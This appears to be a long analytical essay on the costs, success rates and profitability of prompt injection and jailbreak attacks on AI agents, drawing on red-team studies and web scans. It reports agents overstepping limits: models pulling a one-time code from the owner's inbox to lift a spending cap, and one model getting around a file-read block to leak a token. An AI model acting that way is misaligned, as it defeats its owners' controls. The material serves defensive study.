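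Real models don't follow the formula closely. Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks that had already proved strong. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred (the match with the previous paragraph is a coincidence). If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

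One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If attacks never succeed in half of all scenarios and each attempt in the other half has a 2% chance of success, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%. But after 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker will have broken only 43% of the scenarios, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

AutoPI, a program that writes injections and revises the ones that fail, provides a more extreme case. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, tested it on Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 scenarios from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded in four scenarios on the first attempt, and AutoPI raised the total to six with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The other 91 scenarios withstood about 48,000 attempts in total. If each attempt had independently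 had the same 4-in-97 chance of success, fewer than one scenario in 500 would have withstood 150 attempts. A stronger model than the mid-sized one that wrote AutoPI's injections might have succeeded in some of the 91.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the 2026 competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Against several models, successes rose faster than that for a while, possibly because someone had found a good approach and was reusing it.

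Planting text on a public page differs from attacking a model in a laboratory, where a hundred attempts usually means a hundred versions of the text, with feedback after each. On the web, a hundred agents may read the same version, and the attacker may never find out why it failed. If that version fails once against a particular model, it will probably fail against every agent running that model. A successful version may also keep working. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again.

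### Results for recent models

Developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's result for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 comes from *Agent Against Agent* (2026), by outside researchers Wang, Yin and colleagues, who built an attack program called PIMiner.

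| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AgentDojo, attacked by AutoPI | 529 | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
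| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, adaptive attacker | 150 | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 competition scenarios, attacked by PIMiner | 10 | 61.9% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the testers used different scenarios and attackers of different strength. The three rates for Opus 4.6 with no added safeguards show how much the setting alone can matter. No attack succeeded against the model in a coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would, an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded more than three-quarters of the time. An attacker who can choose where to place malicious text will choose the weaker setting, so an average over settings would understate the attacker's chances.

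The low rates for the newest Claude models call for some caution. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the results that Anthropic and Google report from the 2026 competition come from replaying a fixed set of its attacks. The organisers had also given each developer the attacks on its own models so that it could make those models more robust. A low rate on the replay may therefore partly reflect earlier exposure to those attacks. Anthropic itself warned in a system card that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

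Even an adaptive attacker may miss weaknesses. Google's attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios when it could use any method, but in 64% of the same scenarios when Google restricted it to a single family of methods. The unrestricted attacker had evidently used many of its attempts on less effective methods. A model's published rate therefore depends on the attacker and its budget, and a better attacker may succeed more often.

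### What it costs to find a working attack

PIMiner shows that a small team can now search for injections with few resources. It uses one language model to attack another and keeps notes on what worked for use against new targets. Wang, Yin and colleagues first ran it against four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 20 scenarios from each of two test sets. They then gave it ten attempts at each of 21 new scenarios from the 2026 competition. It succeeded in 16 (76.2%) against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 (61.9%) against GPT-5.1, neither of which was among the first four models, and in one against Opus 4.5.

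On Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner's first attempts succeeded 28.6% of the time, compared with an average of 1.0% for the human participants. The comparison favors the program, because it had already practised on Sonnet 4.5, while the human average includes beginners and people trying out half-formed ideas. Still, the result suggests that a program can replace much of the trial and error that Gray Swan relied on hundreds of volunteers to do.

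Wang, Yin and colleagues put the cost of the practice phase at about $20, which covers only the fees for querying the models under attack. The attacking model and its helpers ran on a Claude subscription. At ordinary prices, their work would have cost about $127 more, for a total of roughly $147. Only someone who already has a subscription with capacity to spare could do it for $20.

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model attacks a target thousands of times and a training program rewards it for successes. Wang, Yin and colleagues estimate that this often takes around 10,000 queries, which can cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5. This figure can be compared directly with PIMiner's $20, because both count only the queries to the target. Neither includes the attacker's own computing, which for reinforcement learning means renting or owning the hardware to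 train a model. The trained attackers also tend to work poorly on targets they have not trained against, so their owners may have to pay for training again for each new target. OpenAI's GPT-Red avoids this by training against many targets at once, but Wang, Yin and colleagues say that it needed as much computing as a full round of reinforcement learning for a leading model, which few criminals could afford.

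Damianakis and Psounis tested several attack programs against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in 949 AgentDojo scenarios. They gave each program as much computing as AutoPI used for its broadest search, counting any training beforehand. One alternative to AutoPI, Climbing the Hill, uses reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly resistant targets. Computing is measured in seconds of graphics processor (GPU) time.

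| Program | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | At least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, revising a strong stock text | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, broad search | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% |

AutoPI's attempts were by far the cheapest, but Climbing the Hill broke almost twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broad search with the same amount of computing. An attacker should care about cost per success, which can be high even when each attempt is cheap. The broad search was meant instead to find many distinct ways of breaking a model so that developers could train against them. When AutoPI kept revising one good text, it did much better and used only three-quarters of the allotted computing.

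All these costs are small in dollar terms. AutoPI's broad search made 305,400 attempts and used 96 hours of GPU time. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour, that comes to $288, or less than a tenth of a cent per attempt and about 70 cents per scenario broken.

The figure is so low partly because the target was an open-weight model on the researchers' own hardware. They paid no fees to a developer, and no developer could notice the attacks and close their account. Damianakis and Psounis made no equal-cost comparison for attacks on Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, because their cost figures leave out developer fees. They did not attack the strongest commercial models because running four programs for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

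None of the estimates includes the researchers' salaries or the cost of the designs they abandoned. The training costs are also uncertain. Climbing the Hill trained its released version against paid commercial models and did not report the cost, so Damianakis and Psounis used a lower bound of about 78 GPU-hours. A criminal can avoid part of this expense because the code for PIMiner and AutoPI is public, but he still has to adapt it to a real product and find a page or an inbox that real agents read.

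### Jailbreaks: expert time and spoiled answers

A jailbreaker doesn't need a web page or a victim, so he mainly spends his own time. Copying an old jailbreak takes almost no time but rarely works on the newest models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), ready-made templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases, despite about 50,000 attempts on each of the Claude models tested. Other automated methods reached success rates above 10% in some parts of the study. The study counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

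Experts look for the more valuable *universal jailbreak*, which works across many forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's staff took to find one for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The earlier model took them about 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the labor cost rose from about $17 to over $700. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

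Seven hours is a real obstacle for someone with one forbidden question, but a minor one for someone who can use the result for hundreds of questions or share it with others until the developer blocks it. The seven hours also don't include the years the experts spent acquiring their skill. A novice might need weeks or never succeed.

The answer may then disappoint him. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. Checking this on dangerous questions is difficult, because few people can judge whether the instructions for a weapon would work. The researchers instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then applied eight jailbreaks. They defined the tax as:

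(accuracy before the refusals were added − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy before the refusals were added

In the worst case, the jailbreak reduced accuracy by 92%, so a model that originally solved 90% of the problems would then solve about 7%. Other jailbreaks got past the refusals about as often but reduced accuracy far less, so a high rate of getting past refusals does not guarantee a useful answer.

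The tax lowers V, the value of a success, and leaves p unchanged. It matters most to a user who wants a long and correct piece of work that he cannot check himself. It matters less to someone who wants an insulting poem, because he can see at once whether he has got one. The effect on hijacked agents probably also varies by task, since an agent needs little reasoning to forward a message but a good deal to work through an unfamiliar bank's website.

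### From a success rate to a profit

In the earlier worked example, the attacker broke even if he hijacked 0.15% of the suitable agents that visited his page. Participants in the 2026 competition succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against the most resistant model, so attacking any agent might be profitable.

The two percentages measure different things, however. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Someone who plants text on a web page doesn't know what the next visitor will ask for or which tools the agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That bound holds only for attackers about as skilled as their participants, and Google's experience with Gemini suggests that better attackers may exist.

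Suppose the attacker's text works half the time in the kind of conversation he wrote it for, and one in 200 suitable agents is having such a conversation. His success rate is then 0.25%. He can expect to hijack 2.5 of the 1,000 suitable agents in the example and take $250, at $100 each after recovery. With costs of $150, he makes $100. If he also had to spend $147 on a search like PIMiner's to find the text, he would lose $47, and more if he counted a few hours of his own labour.

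With ten times as many visits, and no extra cost to attract them, the attacker would take $2,500. The small search costs that laboratories report can therefore determine whether a minor attack is profitable, but they hardly matter for a large one. Experiments have shown that finding a working injection is cheap for many models, but that hundreds of attempts against the most resistant ones may achieve almost nothing.

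These experiments cannot measure how many people will attempt such attacks. The volunteers took part because Gray Swan invited them and offered prizes, whereas a criminal has to turn what he steals into money and could spend the same time on phishing.

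## Experiments on what a hijacked agent can be made to do

A hijack's value to the attacker comes only from what the agent then does for him. In the formula for his profit, V is this value, measured as income per hijack. Researchers can roughly bound V by attacking agents themselves in experiments where the agents pay bills, run programs or trade shares. Most of these experiments measure the damage to the agent's owner, which is easier to observe than the attacker's income and can be very different from it.

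The risks of letting an agent act on untrusted content fall into five kinds:

| Risk | What the agent does | What the attacker still needs in order to profit |
|---|---|---|
| Money moved | Pays or refunds someone it should not | A way to keep the money |
| Data disclosed | Gives an outsider private information or a password | A use or a buyer for it |
| Code run | Runs the attacker's program on its owner's computer | Something on that computer worth taking |
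| Resources wasted | Does needless work at its owner's expense | Somebody who benefits from the waste |
| Decisions steered | Buys, sells or recommends what the attacker wants | A stake in the outcome |

These risks overlap, since a disclosed password can lead to a stolen payment. Some do not require a hijack. An agent that believes a false statement may make a bad decision even if nobody has instructed it to.

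Let L be the victim's loss. If a thief gets an agent to pay him $500, V and L are both $500. If a vandal gets it to spend $500 on pointless computing, L is still $500 but V is zero. Victims and their insurers care about L, but an experiment that finds a large L is weak evidence that anyone will carry out the attack for profit, because a criminal who wants money cares about V.

### Money moved

In *I-HITL* ("inalienable human in the loop"), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a spending cap restrains an agent that can read its owner's email. They gave the agent access to the owner's inbox and a digital wallet from the payments company Circle. Raising the wallet's cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers then asked the agent to pay invoices that totaled more than the cap.

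Nine of the ten models tested raised the cap in at least one run by fetching the code from the inbox and entering it. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did so, and instead paid what the cap allowed and told the owner which invoices remained. One run is a low threshold, because a model that raises the cap once in 20 tries counts the same as one that does so every time. Whether a model raised the cap also had little to do with its general ability, so an owner who switches to a better model may find that the cap no longer holds.

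PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) led with a figure of nine in ten models, which came from a test with no attacker. The nine models were trying to finish their owner's task, the invoices were his own, and nobody had tricked them. Adding an email that encouraged the agent to raise the cap made no clear difference overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often when the email was added, because they recognised it as a likely prompt injection and referred the matter to the owner.

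In a third test, closer to theft, the owner asked only for a summary of his inbox, which contained emails from an attacker. Qwen and DeepSeek models frequently raised the cap to send the attacker money without the owner's approval. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in one run, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. The researchers had revised the emails by hand until they worked on as many models as possible, as a criminal would if he didn't know which model each victim used. Emails written for one model might work better.

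The first and third tests together show how an agent's helpfulness can raise V. If a wallet holds $5,000 and its cap is $100, a thief can take at most $100 through an agent that respects the cap and up to $5,000 through one that can lift it. The victim's loss and the thief's takings are nearly equal, and a thief who receives digital currency needs no mules until he wants cash. After the researchers disclosed their results in September 2026, Circle added a warning to its documentation against giving an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives the codes.

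A company can also lose money when customers manipulate its agent. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) compiled 100 messages in which customers of ten kinds of business try to get refunds and other concessions they are not entitled to. These are direct injections because the customer types the message himself. Zhang sent the messages to five models, and two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5 for compliance, with a 4 or 5 counting as a success for the customer.

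| Business | Attack success rate per reply |
|---|---|
| Airline support | About 56% |
| Hotel front desk | About 28% |
| Bank, car dealer, shopping hotline | 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare, second-hand marketplace | 2–6% |

The success rate also varied by model. After adjusting for the type of business and the judge, Zhang estimated it at 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. If every success led to a $100 refund, an attempt that takes a minute to type would be worth $26.50 on average against DeepSeek and $6.50 against Claude.

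Real customers would probably get less than these results suggest. The models had no tools and moved no money, and Zhang scored only their first reply, so a promise counted in full even if a real company's payment system would have refused it. Unlike someone who plants text on a web page, a customer has usually given the company his name and card number, which makes a refund easy to reverse. The ranking of businesses is also rough, because it rests on an average of ten messages for each type.

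Concessions are unusual in that the attacker can gain more than the victim loses. An upgrade to a seat that would otherwise have flown empty costs the airline very little, but it may be worth hundreds of dollars to the passenger. A cash refund, by contrast, costs the airline as much as the passenger receives.

### Data disclosed

The Dutch online bank Bunq has more than 20 million customers and offers them an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, attacked the assistant with a €0.02 transfer. Anyone who sends money to a Bunq customer can add a description, and the testers planted text there. When the customer later asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a phishing message that looked like a request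 from the bank to log in again. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email cannot.

The assistant asked the customer to give the attacker what he wanted but handed over nothing itself, so the attack would have failed if the customer had been suspicious. The attack resembles the gift-card trick that Greshake and colleagues played through Bing Chat, except that the false message appeared inside a banking app, where people expect requests from their bank.

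Sending €0.02 to each of 10,000 customers would cost €200. If each customer who fell for the message yielded €100 after recovery, the attacker would need only one victim in 5,000 to break even. But each transfer costs over 2,000 times as much as one of the emails in Herley's spam campaign, a premium the attacker would pay for credibility. The attacker would also need the targets' account details and an account to send from, and a bank should easily notice thousands of tiny transfers with similar descriptions.

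Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection caught an obvious version of the attack but missed one that resembled ordinary transaction text. The bank has since fixed the weakness, and Blue41 confirmed that the fix works. The case study gives no success rate, and Blue41 has an interest in showing banks that filters are insufficient, so the test establishes only that the attack was possible.

If the agent can act by itself, the attacker doesn't have to persuade a person. Breckenridge and colleagues also sent emails to an agent that could use a browser, and whose owner had again told it to do no more than summarise the inbox. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the emails as coming from the owner and reset his Amazon password to one the attacker had chosen.

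In another experiment, the researchers asked a coding agent to fix a bug, and an outsider's bug report contained a request for a secret access token. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Code software, with settings that barred it from reading the file that held the token. In one run with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the model, Claude Code blocked the model's first two attempts to read the file. The model then reached the file by another route and published the token along with the bug fix. Nothing leaked, because the token was artificial and the model published it to a private copy. The researchers chose both runs as illustrations from among those that succeeded, so the runs show how such an attack unfolds but not how often it would.

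How much the attacker could earn from either success depends on what happens next. An Amazon password lets him order goods with a stored card, but he needs an address where he can safely collect them. An access token may open a company's servers or nothing of interest, and somebody has to find out which. Even if the thief never looks at the token, the company has to replace it and check its records for misuse, so L can be substantial when V is zero.

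### Code run

Programmers increasingly ask agents to check whether software from strangers is safe to use. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that is often critical of the AI industry, demonstrated an attack that makes this check dangerous. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf planted text throughout the source code of a software library. When they asked an agent to assess the library's security, the agent ran the attacker's program on the user's computer. The attack did not require the user to install or trust the library.

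AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. It needed no plug-ins or unusual settings beyond an autonomous mode that both products offer. In this mode, a classifier lets the agent run commands that appear safe and pauses only for those it flags as risky (The Hacker News, 2026), so the attack had to get past both the model and the classifier. Without such a mode, users have to approve commands one by one, which is tedious and may make them careless.

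In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a coding environment, yet Milanov and Khlaaf succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. The tests were set up differently and don't contradict each other, but a measured success rate of 0% evidently applies only to the kinds of attack that the tester tried.

AI Now goes much further and argues that nobody should use an agent that takes in untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code. It reasons that models cannot distinguish data from instructions, and it doubts that developers can fix this in the model. The demonstration supports part of this argument, since it worked against products from two leading companies in their standard form. But AI Now published no success rate, so users deciding whether to accept the risk cannot tell from its results whether the attack works every time or once in a thousand attempts.

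Running code on someone's computer gives an attacker more options than stealing any single item. He can look for passwords, read private files or wait for the owner to log in to a bank. How much he earns depends on whose computer it is. A student's laptop may be worth a few dollars to him, while the laptop of an engineer who maintains a payment system may be worth millions. The attack can reach many computers because software libraries are public, but he has little control over who asks an agent to look at his library. The cheap reading that Carlini and colleagues tested would help him find anything valuable on each computer.

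### Resources wasted

Companies usually pay for language models by the token, so an attacker can cost them money by making an agent write more. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, did this with a malicious tool connected through MCP. The tool returned the right answer, but first it made the agent go through several pointless steps, each of which required writing a long piece of text. They tested six models on 464 simple requests from two standard test sets.

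The largest increase was on one test set, where Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per request but wrote 57,255 with the malicious tool, 658 times as many. The smallest increase for any model was 66-fold. The agents still usually completed their tasks. Mistral Large succeeded on 84% of requests with the benign tool, and with the malicious one it both produced the long output and answered correctly on 78%. A user who checked only the answers would notice little, and safety models that examined the whole exchange flagged it less than 3% of the time. The long outputs also roughly halved the speed of a harmless job running on the same hardware.

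At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a 658-fold increase would raise the cost of a request from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. A person who asks ten questions a day might overlook that, but a company that handles 100,000 requests a day would lose about $57,000 daily until it found the cause.

Zhou and colleagues also ran their tests in a simulator they had built to imitate an agent. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, used the same kind of attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and paid the real bills. Depending on the model, a typical attacked request used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as a normal one. This ratio measures something different from Zhou and colleagues' ratio, which counted output tokens. A real agent rereads its instructions, its list of skills and the conversation so far at each step, so even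 a normal request uses many input tokens, which leaves less room for an attack to multiply the total. Some of the agents also wrote a short program to produce the tedious text instead of writing it out.

The attacker receives none of this money, which goes to the model's developer or to whoever supplies the computing power. V in the formula is therefore zero, and the attack loses money at any success rate. Someone might still carry it out to damage a competitor, to extort a payment for stopping, or to collect fees from a tool he owns that charges for each call. Otherwise, a thief has no reason to choose it over an attack that pays him.

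### Decisions steered

Sellers have the most obvious reason to influence an agent's decisions. When Nestaas and colleagues manipulated shopping recommendations, a person still had to make the purchase. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. In the larger version, 100 buying agents searched among 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, for one that offered certain dishes and amenities. The agents could send messages, negotiate and pay.

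The researchers calculated the customer's benefit from each purchase as:

benefit = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the dishes. If that average is $20, a suitable meal at $20 gives a benefit of $40 − $20 = $20, and an unsuitable one at the same price gives −$20. An unsuitable restaurant that lures the agent away from a suitable one therefore leaves the customer $40 worse off but takes in only $20, from which it must pay for the food.

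Bansal and colleagues tested the buying agents with deceptive restaurant descriptions. Some cited fake awards or reviews, some raised alarm about competitors' hygiene, and some contained instructions to choose a particular restaurant. Only the last kind is prompt injection, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss the others, which are old advertising tricks.

A restaurant could also gain an advantage without lying. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. When the researchers increased the number of search results shown to the buying agents from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. In a real market, sellers would soon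 learn to answer first, and customers would be worse off even though nobody had attacked their agents.

Financial agents face a similar problem with news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied about 10,000 decisions to buy, sell or hold 15 American stocks. Their main agent received price data and selected news, and was instructed to follow market trends. They recorded its decision on genuine input, then added their own text and counted a success whenever this changed the action or the number of shares. As a check, they repeated the original decisions 150 times with nothing added, and none changed.

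Planted instructions changed 14% of the agent's decisions, while fabricated news changed 62%. Two false reports of about 30 words each, both about trouble with a company's executives, succeeded every time on all 15 stocks. In a small follow-up test, one of them had no effect when the researchers removed the source it cited but left the claim unchanged. The agent evidently responded to signs of credibility, which an attacker can easily fake.

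Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. An instruction to ignore its trading policy conflicts with that purpose. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested is the kind of information its policy requires it to act on, so the agent can follow its rules perfectly and still do what the attacker wants.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. One of the four types of planted instruction tried to make the agent misuse tools, but the agent had none. Without that type, the success rate for instructions rises to 16%. The researchers also wrote all the texts in advance and never revised them, whereas programs such as PIMiner improve their instructions after each failure. And a success meant only that the decision changed, which may not be what an attacker needs. In a separate set of 990 runs with false reports of specific events, the decision changed in 543,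 and 87% of those changes went in the direction the report implied.

The main agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model. Wang and Saxena chose it because news loses its trading value within minutes, which favours fast and cheap models. They also tried five of their strongest texts on larger models. These texts changed GPT-4o mini's decision in 65% of cases, GPT-4o's in 44% and GPT-5's in 45%. None of the three was a leading model when the study appeared in October 2026, so rates for current models could be lower, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o.

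In most tests, the researchers labelled the false text as adversarial. The label made a large difference for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a test of 12 strong reports on three stocks, it ignored every labelled report but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines. The other three models in that test did so in 60% to 72% of cases. Some teams of agents resisted the attacks better than a single agent. On GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a single agent, but only 9% of the time when three analyst agents reported to a fourth that combined their views for the trader. When the analysts debated with one another instead, the rate was 74%.

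### Why $16,000 of forced trades may earn $10

Wang and Saxena also estimated how fabricated news would affect a small investor's account and how much the attacker would earn. They simulated an agent trading six stocks at historical prices over two months, with $10,000 of its owner's money and the ability to borrow another $10,000. Some figures come from the simulation and others from a rough calculation.

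| Per agent | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing a false report | Under $0.01 | Estimate |
| Orders that a false report causes | About $16,000 | Simulation |
| Change in the owner's result, one report | +$30 (good news), +$125 (bad news) | Simulation |
| Change in the owner's result, two-month campaign | +$1,309 (good news), −$309 (bad news) | Simulation |
| Cost to the owner of moving the price | $5–20 | Estimate |
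| Attacker's profit | About $10 | Estimate |

The $16,000 is the value of what the agent trades, not a loss. If the agent buys $16,000 of shares, its owner has the shares and can sell them when he discovers the mistake. His only immediate loss comes from his own order pushing the price up slightly, so that he pays perhaps $10 more than he would have a moment earlier. An attacker who bought the same shares in advance can sell them at the higher price and collect roughly that amount, or about six cents for every $100 he makes the agent spend.

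After that, the owner's result depends on the market. In the simulation, false good news made the agent buy during a period when most of the six stocks rose, so the average victim ended up $1,309 richer than without the attack. One stock accounted for much of this gain. The victim of false bad news missed some of the rise and was $309 worse off. The false good news still harmed its victims by exposing them to risks they had not chosen. The largest fall in their accounts' value grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points. In a falling market, the same purchases could have caused heavy losses, and the attacker would have received none of that money either.

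The effect can be far larger when many traders react at once. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and American shares lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Most of the loss was a temporary fall in the price of shares that their owners kept, so it did not go to the hackers. Only someone who had bet on a fall beforehand could have profited.

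Agents could make such bets more attractive because thousands of them may read the same post and respond alike. If the attacker earned $10 from each agent, 10,000 agents acting on one post would bring him $100,000, and the text would cost him less than a cent. He might earn more if their orders arrived within seconds of each other, since that would move the price further. Wang and Saxena did not simulate this, and nobody knows how many agents with similar instructions follow the same sources.

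The fraction of a cent is also the smallest of his costs. He has to get the post into the news that the agents read, and to profit from it he needs capital, a brokerage account and the speed to trade ahead of the agents. Wang and Saxena's basic attacker can only post, so he earns nothing in their main experiment. An attacker who can also trade faces a risk that someone who hides text on a web page can usually avoid. His broker has a record of his name and of his purchase shortly before a false report moved the price, and regulators already treat such false posts as market manipulation. In Becker's terms, he has a higher k, and the expected penalty could easily exceed $10 per agent.

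## Observation: what has been planted in web pages, links and email

To find out how many people are trying to hijack agents, security companies and academics have searched web archives, their customers' traffic and email for planted instructions. They find attempts, but outsiders usually don't know whether an agent has ever read a planted text, let alone obeyed it.

### Searching the public web

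In the scan behind its April 2026 forecast, Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. The search had three steps:

1. A program picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page or looked out of place.
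3. People reviewed the results.

The second and third steps were necessary because most pages with such phrases are about prompt injection. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote the same words attackers use.

Google sorted most of what remained into pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and two categories it considered malicious, data theft and destruction. The attempts to steal data were few and crude, and the example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Researchers had published much better methods in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them. Most of the destructive pages contained instructions for an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought these instructions were unlikely to work.

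Google repeated the search on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so it is hard to tell whether the increase was chance. It could easily have been if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300, unless a few large sites were responsible for most of the increase. The archive also leaves out sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media.

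Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the kind of counts that Google left out. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After reviewing 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about every four months. But agents do not choose pages at random, and a fraudster can make an encounter much more likely by pushing his page up the search results.

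Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites), so one site can change the totals substantially. In the full collection, which also includes results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, two hosts accounted for 1,463 pages containing a request for the reader to tell a story. If Google counted pages, a single site owner could have caused much of the 32% rise in its count.

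Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on injections its monitoring had detected. The table shows Unit 42's results beside those of Khodayari and colleagues, in roughly matching categories.

| Aim of the planted text | Palo Alto Networks | Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or corrupted output | 28.6% | 55.0% |
| Destructive commands | 14.2% | 1.0% |
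| Approval of content that a reviewer should reject | 9.5% | No such category |
| Keeping AI away or protecting content | 8.1% | 26.6% |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Unauthorised payments | 6.2% | No such category |
| Exposing automated visitors | Not listed | 20.1% |
| Theft of data | Not listed | 0.1% |

Neither column adds up to 100%, because Palo Alto Networks put about a quarter of its cases under "others" and Khodayari and colleagues could give one injection several labels. Palo Alto Networks also gave no total, so the number of pages behind its 6.2% for unauthorised payments is unknown.

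The academic scan may have missed fraud because of its search phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but most of the phrases they searched for were commands to do exactly that. A page that presents a payment as a normal part of the job would not have matched. They describe their count as a lower bound, since they could also have missed text in other languages, text inside images, and pages that show the instructions only to AI agents.

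### Pranks and defences against crawlers

The people who plant these texts have different motives, and the motive largely determines how successful an injection must be to be worth planting.

| Motive | Typical planter | Gain from a success | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank or experiment | Owner of a personal site | Amusement, or an answer to a question | A few minutes |
| Deterring crawlers | Website owner | Less copying by machines | A few minutes |
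| Promotion | Business, job applicant, academic | A sale, an interview, a good review | Embarrassment or rejection if someone notices |
| Fraud | Criminal | Money | Attracting agents, keeping the money, risk of punishment |

Pranksters and opponents of crawlers planted most of the injections that the web scans found. A crawler is a program that collects pages automatically, for example to supply a search engine or train a language model. The most common injection in the academic collection was an instruction to return random numbers, which appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Site owners themselves planted about 81% of the injections from Common Crawl, more than half of them in the technical headers that a server sends with each page and a browser does not display. Google also found a site designed to lure AI readers to a second page, where the text never stops loading.

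Some hidden instructions are meant to detect answers written by AI. A forum or an employer can hide an instruction telling any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word, then check the answers for that word. These instructions count as prompt injections because a third party is instructing someone else's agent, but the forum or employer may have a good reason for using them.

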